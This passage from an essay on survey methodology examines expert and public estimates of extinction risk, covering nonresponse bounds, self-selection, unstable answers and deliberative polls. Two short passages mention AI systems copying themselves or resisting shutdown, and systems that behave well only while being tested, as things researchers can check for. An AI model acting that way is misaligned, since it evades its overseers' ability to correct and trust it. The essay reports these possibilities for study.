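The 2026 Harvard event comes closer to testing newcomers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments that colleagues had suggested, and the audience asked questions afterward. The audience's median estimate rose, as described earlier, and Kestin and Soares break down the change by how much people said they already knew.

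| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all, and the mean changes treat each answer as the midpoint of its band.)

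Newcomers changed their estimates most, which is what we would expect if exposure raises estimates and most of the effect comes early. That would also explain why 80 hours changed the sceptics' estimates so little in the adversarial collaboration. But newcomers could also have moved most because people without a settled view are more easily influenced by whatever they have just heard, whether or not it is right.

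Another result counts against the first explanation's claim that study steadily raises estimates. If it did, the self-described experts should have given the highest estimates before the talk, but people who knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried than people who had barely encountered them. After the talk, those with less prior exposure gave the higher estimates.

Self-selection could have hidden such a pattern. A person who knows the subject well might go to a talk on it out of professional interest, but someone who knows little about it is more likely to attend a talk on a book with that title if they are already anxious. The audience would then include worried newcomers and experts with varying levels of worry, and the two groups could give similar estimates before the talk even if studying the subject generally raises people's estimates. The audience was unusual.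 Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters polled in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

Some of the 40 people who completed only the first questionnaire may have left unimpressed. If none of the 40 would have raised their estimate, the share who raised theirs would fall from 33% to 22%. Another 24 people answered only the second questionnaire, so their change is unknown.

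Social pressure is harder to measure. Respondents had just spent an hour listening to an author explain why everyone may die, and some may have felt that a higher number was the polite or intelligent answer. The poll was anonymous, which would have reduced the pressure, but people can want to agree with a speaker even in private. The organisers also asked about earlier exposure only after the event. After hearing a confident expert, a person might have downgraded "a great deal" to "a moderate amount", which would blur the comparison between groups. Soares was the speaker and also wrote the paper with Kestin, though they acknowledge most of these problems.

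Without a comparison group or a later questionnaire, nobody can tell how much of the change lasted even a week. Field's short reading passage had no clear effect on AI researchers, so a live event may persuade people in ways that the arguments alone do not. A stronger test would randomly assign people to study the best case for concern, the best case against it, or both, and question them again months later. It would need participants who hadn't volunteered because of the subject, and enough pay to keep them in the study.

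### Specialists who believe in God

Philosophy has a similar dispute about specialists in philosophy of religion. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, a large poll of professional philosophers, 72.8% were atheists and 14.6% were theists. Skeptic Ink (2013), a blog, reported that only about 21% of specialists in philosophy of religion were atheists, compared with 87% of other philosophers. (These two shares must leave out people who chose neither answer, or the overall figure would be higher than 72.8%.) The blogger gives two explanations, which parallel those for existential risk. Either people who study the arguments discover good reasons to believe in God, or people who believe in God choose to study the arguments. The blogger strongly suspects the second but has no direct evidence for it.

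It is also easy to argue that the gap comes from knowledge. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, from Reflections on What Matters, argues that the atheism of most philosophers is weak evidence about whether God exists, because philosophers of religion are the relevant experts. A specialist in the philosophy of mathematics may not have read a serious argument for theism since university. Much the same argument supports surveying people who study existential risk, and readers who accept it in one field need a reason to reject it in the other.

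For *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018), Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion what had led them to specialise in the field, what they believed, and whether their beliefs had changed since they became philosophers. De Cruz concludes that upbringing, education and other influences with no bearing on the truth definitely shape their philosophical views, and that this should probably worry them. The influence may be larger than respondents reported, because people can't identify everything that has affected them and philosophers like to think that arguments guide them.

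Such influences can also affect how people weigh the arguments once they are specialists. De Cruz cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God's existence more favourably and atheists did the same for arguments against. More study would not necessarily bring the two groups together, since each would still think its own side had the better case. The specialists would therefore probably agree whether or not the arguments were any good, so an outsider can't learn much about the arguments from their agreement, though this doesn't show that theism is false.

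### Specialists who agree about the climate

Agreement rises with expertise in climate science as well. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of about 3,100 Earth scientists, which asked whether human activity was a significant cause of changes in global temperature. Overall, 82% said yes. Of the 77 climate specialists who published mainly on climate change, 75 said yes, compared with 47% of economic geologists, many of whom work with mining and oil companies.

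This looks like the same pattern as in philosophy of religion. Only about 31% of those invited to the survey replied, and 77 specialists is a small group. Someone who worries about the climate is also more likely to become a climate scientist. So the fact that agreement rises with expertise doesn't by itself show whether the specialists are right.

The two cases differ in what else we know about each field. Measurements can prove climate scientists wrong, and models published in the 1970s and 1980s predicted later warming fairly well. The central idea also came from people who weren't already worried about warming. Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet, expected the result to be pleasant. Outsiders who checked the specialists' work have also ended up agreeing with it. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the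 temperature records, led a team that reanalysed them, and announced in 2012 that humans had caused almost all of the warming.

Philosophers of religion have no measurements to test their claims against, so an atheist cannot check theists' work by trying to reproduce a result. Some philosophers do change their minds, but in both directions, toward theism and away from it.

### Where existential risk fits

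Existential risks differ in how easily others can check the evidence. Asteroid risk is close to the climate case, because astronomers can count asteroids and anyone with a telescope can check the count. This fits the 2022 tournament, where specialists and superforecasters agreed about natural causes.

The debate over extinction from AI currently looks more like philosophy of religion. Many people enter AI safety because they are already worried, the main arguments rest on assumptions that the other side doesn't share, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. De Cruz repeats an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction about language that most Harvard students rejected, though both groups had access to the same arguments. In Bensinger's survey, estimates of AI risk also varied by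 institution.

The comparison with religion is limited because parents pass on religious beliefs to their children, whereas very few people grew up expecting AI to destroy humanity. Most worried specialists must have come to that view as adults because some argument or event persuaded them, even if it failed to persuade others who then took different jobs.

A few prominent people also became worried after long careers building AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began warning about extinction in 2023. Their worry is better evidence than that of someone who joined a safety organisation at 22, because they hadn't entered the field out of fear. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, still considers such fears misplaced. Hinton and Bengio could offer only their reasons, which LeCun already knew, whereas Muller's reanalysis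 of the temperature records gave other doubters a result they could check.

Parts of the question are becoming easier to test. Researchers can check whether an AI system copies itself or resists being shut down, and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that such demonstrations would raise their estimates. If sceptics with no professional stake in the danger moved towards the specialists' estimates as results came in, that would be much better evidence that the gap comes from knowledge than agreement among the specialists. Selection would look more likely if the tests found no such behaviour and the specialists kept their estimates the same.

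## How to judge which sampling problem is larger

Someone planning or reading a survey today can estimate how wrong it might be without waiting for tests of AI systems to show whether specialists were right. They need to decide what the survey is supposed to measure, work out how far self-selection and unstable answers could each move the result, and add the effect of chance.

### Choosing the target

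A survey can be used to estimate what a group thinks now, how large the risk is, or what the group would think after studying the arguments.

If a survey is meant to measure a profession's current opinion, a sample of specialists covers the wrong people. A researcher who makes up an estimate of 5% on the spot also introduces an error, because the survey records a view that the researcher doesn't hold.

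Neither kind of sample directly measures what a profession would think after studying the question. Most people in a wide sample haven't studied it, and the specialists in a narrow sample chose to study it, perhaps because they were already worried.

The best sample for estimating one quantity can be the worst for estimating another. Suppose a profession's median estimate of the risk is 5% now and would be 12% after a month of study, while the best evidence supports 2%. A wide survey finds 6% and a survey of specialists finds 14%. The wide survey is closer to current opinion and to the figure the evidence supports, but the specialist survey is closer to what the profession would think after study.

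### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious way to allow for non-response is to assume nothing about the people who didn't reply. The economist Charles Manski set out this method in 1989. It starts from the identity

true share = (reply rate × share among repliers) + (non-reply rate × share among non-repliers).

Suppose 15% of the invited researchers reply, and 40% of those give extinction at least a 10% chance. The share among the 85% who don't reply is unknown and could be anything from zero to 100%. The share among all invited researchers is therefore between 6% (0.15 × 0.40) and 91% (6% + 85%).

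The distance between these worst-case bounds equals the non-reply rate, so inviting more people doesn't reduce it unless a larger fraction replies. Medians are even less certain. When more than half of the people invited don't reply, the true median could be any number from 0% to 100%.

The bounds are more useful when nearly everyone answers. *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (Manski, 2016) reviews their use for government statistics, where response rates can be very high. In *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021), the bounds were correct but not much help. They put the share of adults employed before Norway's first Covid lockdown between 30% and 83%, based on a survey that about 47% of invited people completed. Official records gave the true figure as 57%.

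To get a narrower range, a reader has to assume something about the people who didn't reply. The table shows how several assumptions affect the range in the example of the AI researchers.

| Assumption about non-repliers | True share who give at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 91% |
| Between 10% and 50% of them give at least a 10% chance | 14.5% to 48.5% |
| Their share is within 10 points of the repliers' share | 31.5% to 48.5% |
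| Their share is up to 20 points lower than the repliers' share | 23% to 40% |
| Their share is the same as the repliers' share | 40% |

Surveys usually publish the repliers' answer, which relies on the assumption in the last row. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, show how much this assumption can matter, using a New York Times and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024 in which about 1.4% of the voters called took part. Among respondents who chose Donald Trump or Joe Biden, Trump had 54.4%, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about the other voters, the estimate became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Under the fairly mild assumption that non-respondents were up to 10 points more favourable to Biden than respondents were, it became 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points, which removed Trump's lead.

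### Following up people who didn't reply

Researchers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by choosing a random subset of the non-repliers and spending heavily to reach them. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) combined this method with worst-case bounds in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*. In one survey experiment, 536 of 1,980 participants had not answered. Following up with 100 of them made the range of possible effects 3.6 times narrower.

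The width of the range after a follow-up is

non-reply rate × share of the follow-up group who still don't reply.

Suppose the organisers of the researcher survey follow up with 400 non-repliers, 240 of them (60%) answer, and a quarter of those 240 give extinction at least a 10% chance. The lower bound rises from 6% to 6% + 0.85 × 0.60 × 25%, or about 19%. The gap between the bounds falls from 85 points to 0.85 × 40%, or 34 points, so the upper bound is about 53%. Sampling error adds a few points of uncertainty to each bound.

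Getting 60% would be hard. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, sends courier letters with a larger payment to a random subset of the households that ignore its first invitations. DeBell (2022), in *Experimental Effects of Advance Postcards, Survey Title, Questionnaire Length, and Questionnaire Content*, reports on a follow-up to a large American election survey. The researchers enclosed $5, sent up to six letters and eventually offered $20 more. 34% of the earlier non-respondents replied. At that rate, the range in the example would still be 56 points wide. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, doubts that intensive follow-up is feasible, since even academic surveys that run for months struggle to reach 40%. Müller and Bostrom got answers from three of the 28 people they pursued, a rate that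 would narrow the range by only about a tenth.

A survey of AI researchers might do better to offer larger payments to a random sample of non-respondents than to pay every respondent a little. AI Impacts describes paying some 2,000 respondents $50 each, about $100,000 in total. The same sum would let it offer $250 each to 400 randomly chosen non-respondents. Their questionnaire should be very short, because a second page in DeBell's study cut the reply rate among earlier non-respondents from 37% to 30%, and a follow-up on extinction needs only one or two questions. Even so, $250 may not persuade well-paid researchers who think the subject is silly, and they are the people the organisers most need to hear from.

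### Randomised payments and invitations

A cheaper test is to vary the payment at random and compare the answers. Dutz and colleagues offered people different odds of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Of those with no chance of winning, 45.7% took part, compared with 51.6% of those offered the best odds. Among participants with no chance of winning, 7.5% said they had applied for unemployment benefits since the lockdown, compared with 10.4% of participants offered the best odds. Because the offers were random, the share of applicants should have been about the same among all the people invited at each level, so the payment apparently attracted different people to take part. It is unlikely to have changed how people answered, because 98% of the answers about benefits matched official records.

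The group paid more to take part was less representative. Its participants had earned about 30% more than the average adult before the lockdown, while unpaid participants had earned about 18% more. Reminders had the opposite effect on the mix of participants. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never noticed it. A survey of AI researchers probably misses both sceptics who decline and busy people who overlook the email, and a method that recruits more of one group may recruit few of the other.

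Researchers can use a randomised payment to correct a result as well as to detect a problem, if they assume that the payment makes people more willing to reply by the same amount, whatever their opinion. They can then compare the paid and unpaid groups to estimate how opinion affects replying. When Bailey applied this method to a 2019 American survey, support for Trump in the Midwest came out 10 points higher than with ordinary weighting. But if a payment appeals mainly to one side, the correction can make the result less accurate.

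Organisers can randomise the invitation in the same way. DeBell found that a short, plain title got a reply rate about two percentage points higher than a title mentioning families and Covid-19, a difference that chance could explain. Including political questions made no detectable difference either. As with the logos on Grace's invitations, reply rates alone can't show whether different people replied. In a survey about extinction, organisers could tell a random half of researchers that the survey is about AI progress and the other half that it is about AI and human survival, then compare their estimates. Both halves should read the same introduction before answering, so that the invitation affects who takes part but influences their answers as little as possible.

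Such a test needs many replies. If each version drew 150, the share of respondents who put the probability of extinction at 10% or more could easily differ by 11 points through chance alone. With 1,500 replies to each version, that would fall to about 3.5 points. Even a precise finding of no difference wouldn't rule out bias, because some people would refuse both versions.

### Early and late replies

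Organisers who can't afford an experiment often compare people who replied at once with people who needed reminders. They assume that late repliers resemble people who never reply. The comparison costs nothing, since survey software records reply dates, but it can be badly misleading.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Correction for nonignorable nonresponse bias in the estimation of turnout*, checked the assumption with data from the same election follow-up that DeBell describes. Among people who replied, 85.8% said they had voted in 2020, but official turnout was 66.4%. Treating everyone who never replied as similar to the late repliers lowered the estimate only to 83.8%. Some respondents may have falsely said they voted, but if most told the truth, the people who never replied were much less likely to have voted than even the late repliers.

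Li and colleagues got much closer by assuming instead that having voted had the same effect on people's willingness to reply in both rounds of letters. Their estimate was 66.6%, but with a wide 95% confidence interval of 52% to 81%.

If late repliers to a survey of AI researchers gave much lower estimates than early ones, that would be a clear warning of nonresponse bias. Finding no difference would be only slightly reassuring, because people who reply after several reminders may still have little in common with people who never reply.

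### Testing for unstable answers

Organisers can check whether people hold stable views by asking them the same question twice. If each answer is a settled view plus a random error, and the errors in the two rounds are unrelated, the correlation between the rounds equals the share of the variation that comes from settled views. A correlation of 0.6 would mean 40% of the variation is noise. The second round should come within a few weeks, before many people have reason to change their minds.

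Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, matched 49 AI researchers' answers from 2016 and 2019. The group's date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant. It could reflect unstable answers, or a real change of mind during three eventful years. Because the question was about dates, the result doesn't show whether researchers would give the same estimates of extinction risk if asked again.

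A retest can't detect an error that the wording causes both times. To find such errors, organisers have to give random halves of the sample different wordings. If two wordings of the same question produce results 10 points apart, at least one result must be wrong by 5 points or more. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, as in those by Grace and colleagues, researchers forecast earlier dates when they gave a number of years instead of a probability. Their timelines were 57% shorter. The answers don't show which format was closer to what researchers believed, or whether either was close.

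Another option is to let people say they have no opinion, as in Bishop's experiment with an invented law. However, Jon Krosnick and colleagues, in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), found that leaving out this option didn't make people's answers less consistent over time. The option appealed most to people who put little effort into the survey, some of whom probably had real opinions. The share who choose "no opinion" is therefore only a rough measure of how many have no view. Organisers can also leave the option out for a random half of respondents. If the median is about the same in both halves, people without an opinion aren't affecting the median much.

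The last method is to inform people before asking them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls for this purpose in the 1980s, and the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* counts more than 150 of them in 50 countries. Organisers invite a random sample of citizens, measure their opinions, have them discuss the issue in a structured way, and measure their opinions again. A control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the discussion. In one poll, people who learned about the use of AI in placing refugees, running welfare-to-work programmes and deciding on parole became more supportive of it.

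Of the available methods, a deliberative poll comes closest to measuring what a group would think after studying a subject, without relying on people who chose it as a career. But the result depends on the briefing and the choice of experts, and the two sides might struggle to agree on a fair briefing about extinction. A deliberative poll also takes much more of people's time than an ordinary survey, so self-selection could return when they decide whether to attend.

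### Combining the errors

Statisticians combine different errors by calculating the mean squared error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far off the result would be on average if researchers repeated the survey many times. Variance measures how much the result would change by chance from one repetition to the next. For the mean of *n* independent answers, the variance is *σ*²/*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual answers. The square root of the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, gives a typical error in percentage points. Dominitz and Manski complain that pollsters publish only the part of this error due to chance, although survey statisticians have recommended using mean squared error for decades.

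In an invented example, individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. A survey of 50 specialists has a selection bias of 10 points, while a wide survey of 2,500 people has a bias of 4 points from unstable answers. The table adds two variations to show which errors a larger sample can and can't reduce.

| Sample | Bias | Chance error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 specialists | 10 points | 3.5 points | 10.6 points |
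| 500 specialists | 10 points | 1.1 points | 10.1 points |
| 50 people from the wide group | 4 points | 3.5 points | 5.3 points |
| 2,500 people from the wide group | 4 points | 0.5 points | 4.0 points |

Surveying ten times as many specialists would hardly improve the result, because nearly all of their error is bias. For the original 50 to do better than the wide survey, their squared bias plus their variance of 12.5 would have to be below 16.25, so their bias would have to be less than about 2 points. If the wide survey's bias were 12 points instead of 4, even the original 50 specialists would do better.

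The biases in this example are made up. Real ones are hard to estimate, and the tests above usually give only a range for each. A follow-up might suggest that self-selection raised a result by 3 to 12 points, and a wording experiment might suggest an error of at least 5 points in the other sample. Those ranges overlap, so it would be unclear which sample is better. One survey can also have both biases. If worried people reply more often and the format pushes answers up, the two add together, but they partly cancel if the format pushes answers down.

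A comparison between two samples also makes sense only if both biases refer to the same target.

### Do most AI researchers take extinction seriously?

The aim here is to learn what a profession thinks now, which requires a wide sample. "Seriously" also needs a definition, because the result depends on the threshold. On the long-run question in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but only 38% gave them at least a 10% chance.

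AI Impacts says people have often assumed that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. Worst-case bounds are enough to refute that. Even if no non-replier would have said 5% or more, about 9% of the invited researchers did. The bounds can't settle whether most researchers would say 5% or more, because the true share would fall just below half if those who would were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the others.

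Self-selection could therefore determine whether the group is a narrow majority, but unstable answers are probably the larger problem. The best evidence against self-selection comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject, and they are also the most likely to have made up a number.

A survey team could ask a random half of the researchers for odds instead of percentages, then ask everyone again a month later. This would show how much of the 58% reflects a settled view, and it would cost very little compared with the rest of the survey.

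### Does the public want AI development slowed?

This question is also about current opinion, but the opinion is a preference rather than a probability estimate. Specialists have no special knowledge of what the public wants, so there is no reason to use a narrow sample.

Self-selection can cause errors of several percentage points even in a well-run survey. In the Norwegian survey, 58% of participants in the group offered the most money to take part had a job after the lockdown, about 8 points above the true rate. An error of that size could change which side has the majority if a poll found 53% in favour of slowing AI down, but not if it found 70%.

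Unstable answers probably matter more. Very few American voters put AI among their most important issues, so many may never have considered how fast it should develop. The question also doesn't say under what conditions development would slow. Someone could favour slower development if every country agreed to it, but oppose it if China went ahead or if it delayed new medicines. Pollsters could mention each of these conditions to a random part of the sample. If support stayed above half in every case, they could reasonably say that the public wants development slowed, but if it ranged from 35% to 75%, it would be accurate to say that opinion depends on the conditions.

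It would still be unclear what people would want after learning more. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll in October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 more from Colorado, and control groups. The poll was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, so its results can't be applied to the pace of AI development. A legislator who wants to know how voters would react next month needs an ordinary poll with several question wordings. A deliberative poll would be more useful for judging whether support would last through a long public debate.

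### How likely is extinction by an engineered pathogen by 2100?

The quantity being estimated is now the risk itself. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.01%, which is 200 times lower.

Ratios, or powers of ten, are a better measure of error here than percentage points. If the right answer were 0.01%, an estimate of 2% would be wrong by less than 2 points, but a government relying on it would expect 200 times too much danger. When errors are measured as ratios, an estimate that is ten times too high is as wrong as one that is ten times too low.

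For the public, unstable answers would almost certainly be the larger problem. Asking for odds instead of percentages, and giving examples of rare events, changed the public's estimates of the probability of human extinction nearly a millionfold, so at least one set of estimates must have been wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand or more.

For specialists and skilled forecasters, self-selection is probably the larger error. It is unlikely to explain the whole 200-fold gap, because the two surveys were 14 years apart and asked different questions, and not all the Oxford participants were specialists in pathogens. Even with ideal sampling, both groups could be far from the truth, because their members have never seen such an event and may share the same mistaken assumptions.

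Organisers could reduce the problem by splitting the question into parts. Virologists can estimate how easily a modified virus might spread, security analysts can estimate how many groups would want to release one, and public health researchers can assess whether isolated populations would escape it. People don't need to be worried about extinction to answer these questions, so organisers can recruit from whole professions. Someone still has to combine the answers, and the chance that a pathogen kills everyone would remain very uncertain.

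### Which technical failure is most dangerous?

A funder might ask researchers which AI failure is most dangerous in order to decide which safety research to support. Possible failures include systems that pursue goals nobody intended and systems that behave well only while people are testing them. The funder wants to know what researchers would think after studying the failures or, ideally, which failure is actually the most dangerous.

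A wide sample would do badly at ranking failures described in technical terms. Most of Field's respondents had little or no familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence", and many researchers would have to guess from the names. A paragraph describing each failure would help, but respondents would still understand it less well than people who have worked on the problem.

Specialists' self-selection does less harm to a ranking than to a probability. If worried people simply give every failure twice the probability that others would, the order stays the same. The danger is selection by school of thought. A team that has spent ten years on one kind of failure will probably rank it highly, and its members have probably persuaded one another. When colleagues' answers resemble each other, the number of independent opinions is roughly

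*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of respondents, *k* is the number from each team, and *ρ* is the correlation between teammates' answers. Fifty specialists from five teams of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about 14 independent ones. Inviting two people from each of 25 teams would raise that to about 38.

Self-selection by school of thought is therefore probably the main error in a specialist survey, although unstable answers still contribute some error. The medians for Clarke and colleagues' five scenarios were so close that a few more replies from one organisation could have changed the order. A funder would be safer supporting work on several of the scenarios than only on the one ranked first, and should let respondents name one that isn't on the list.
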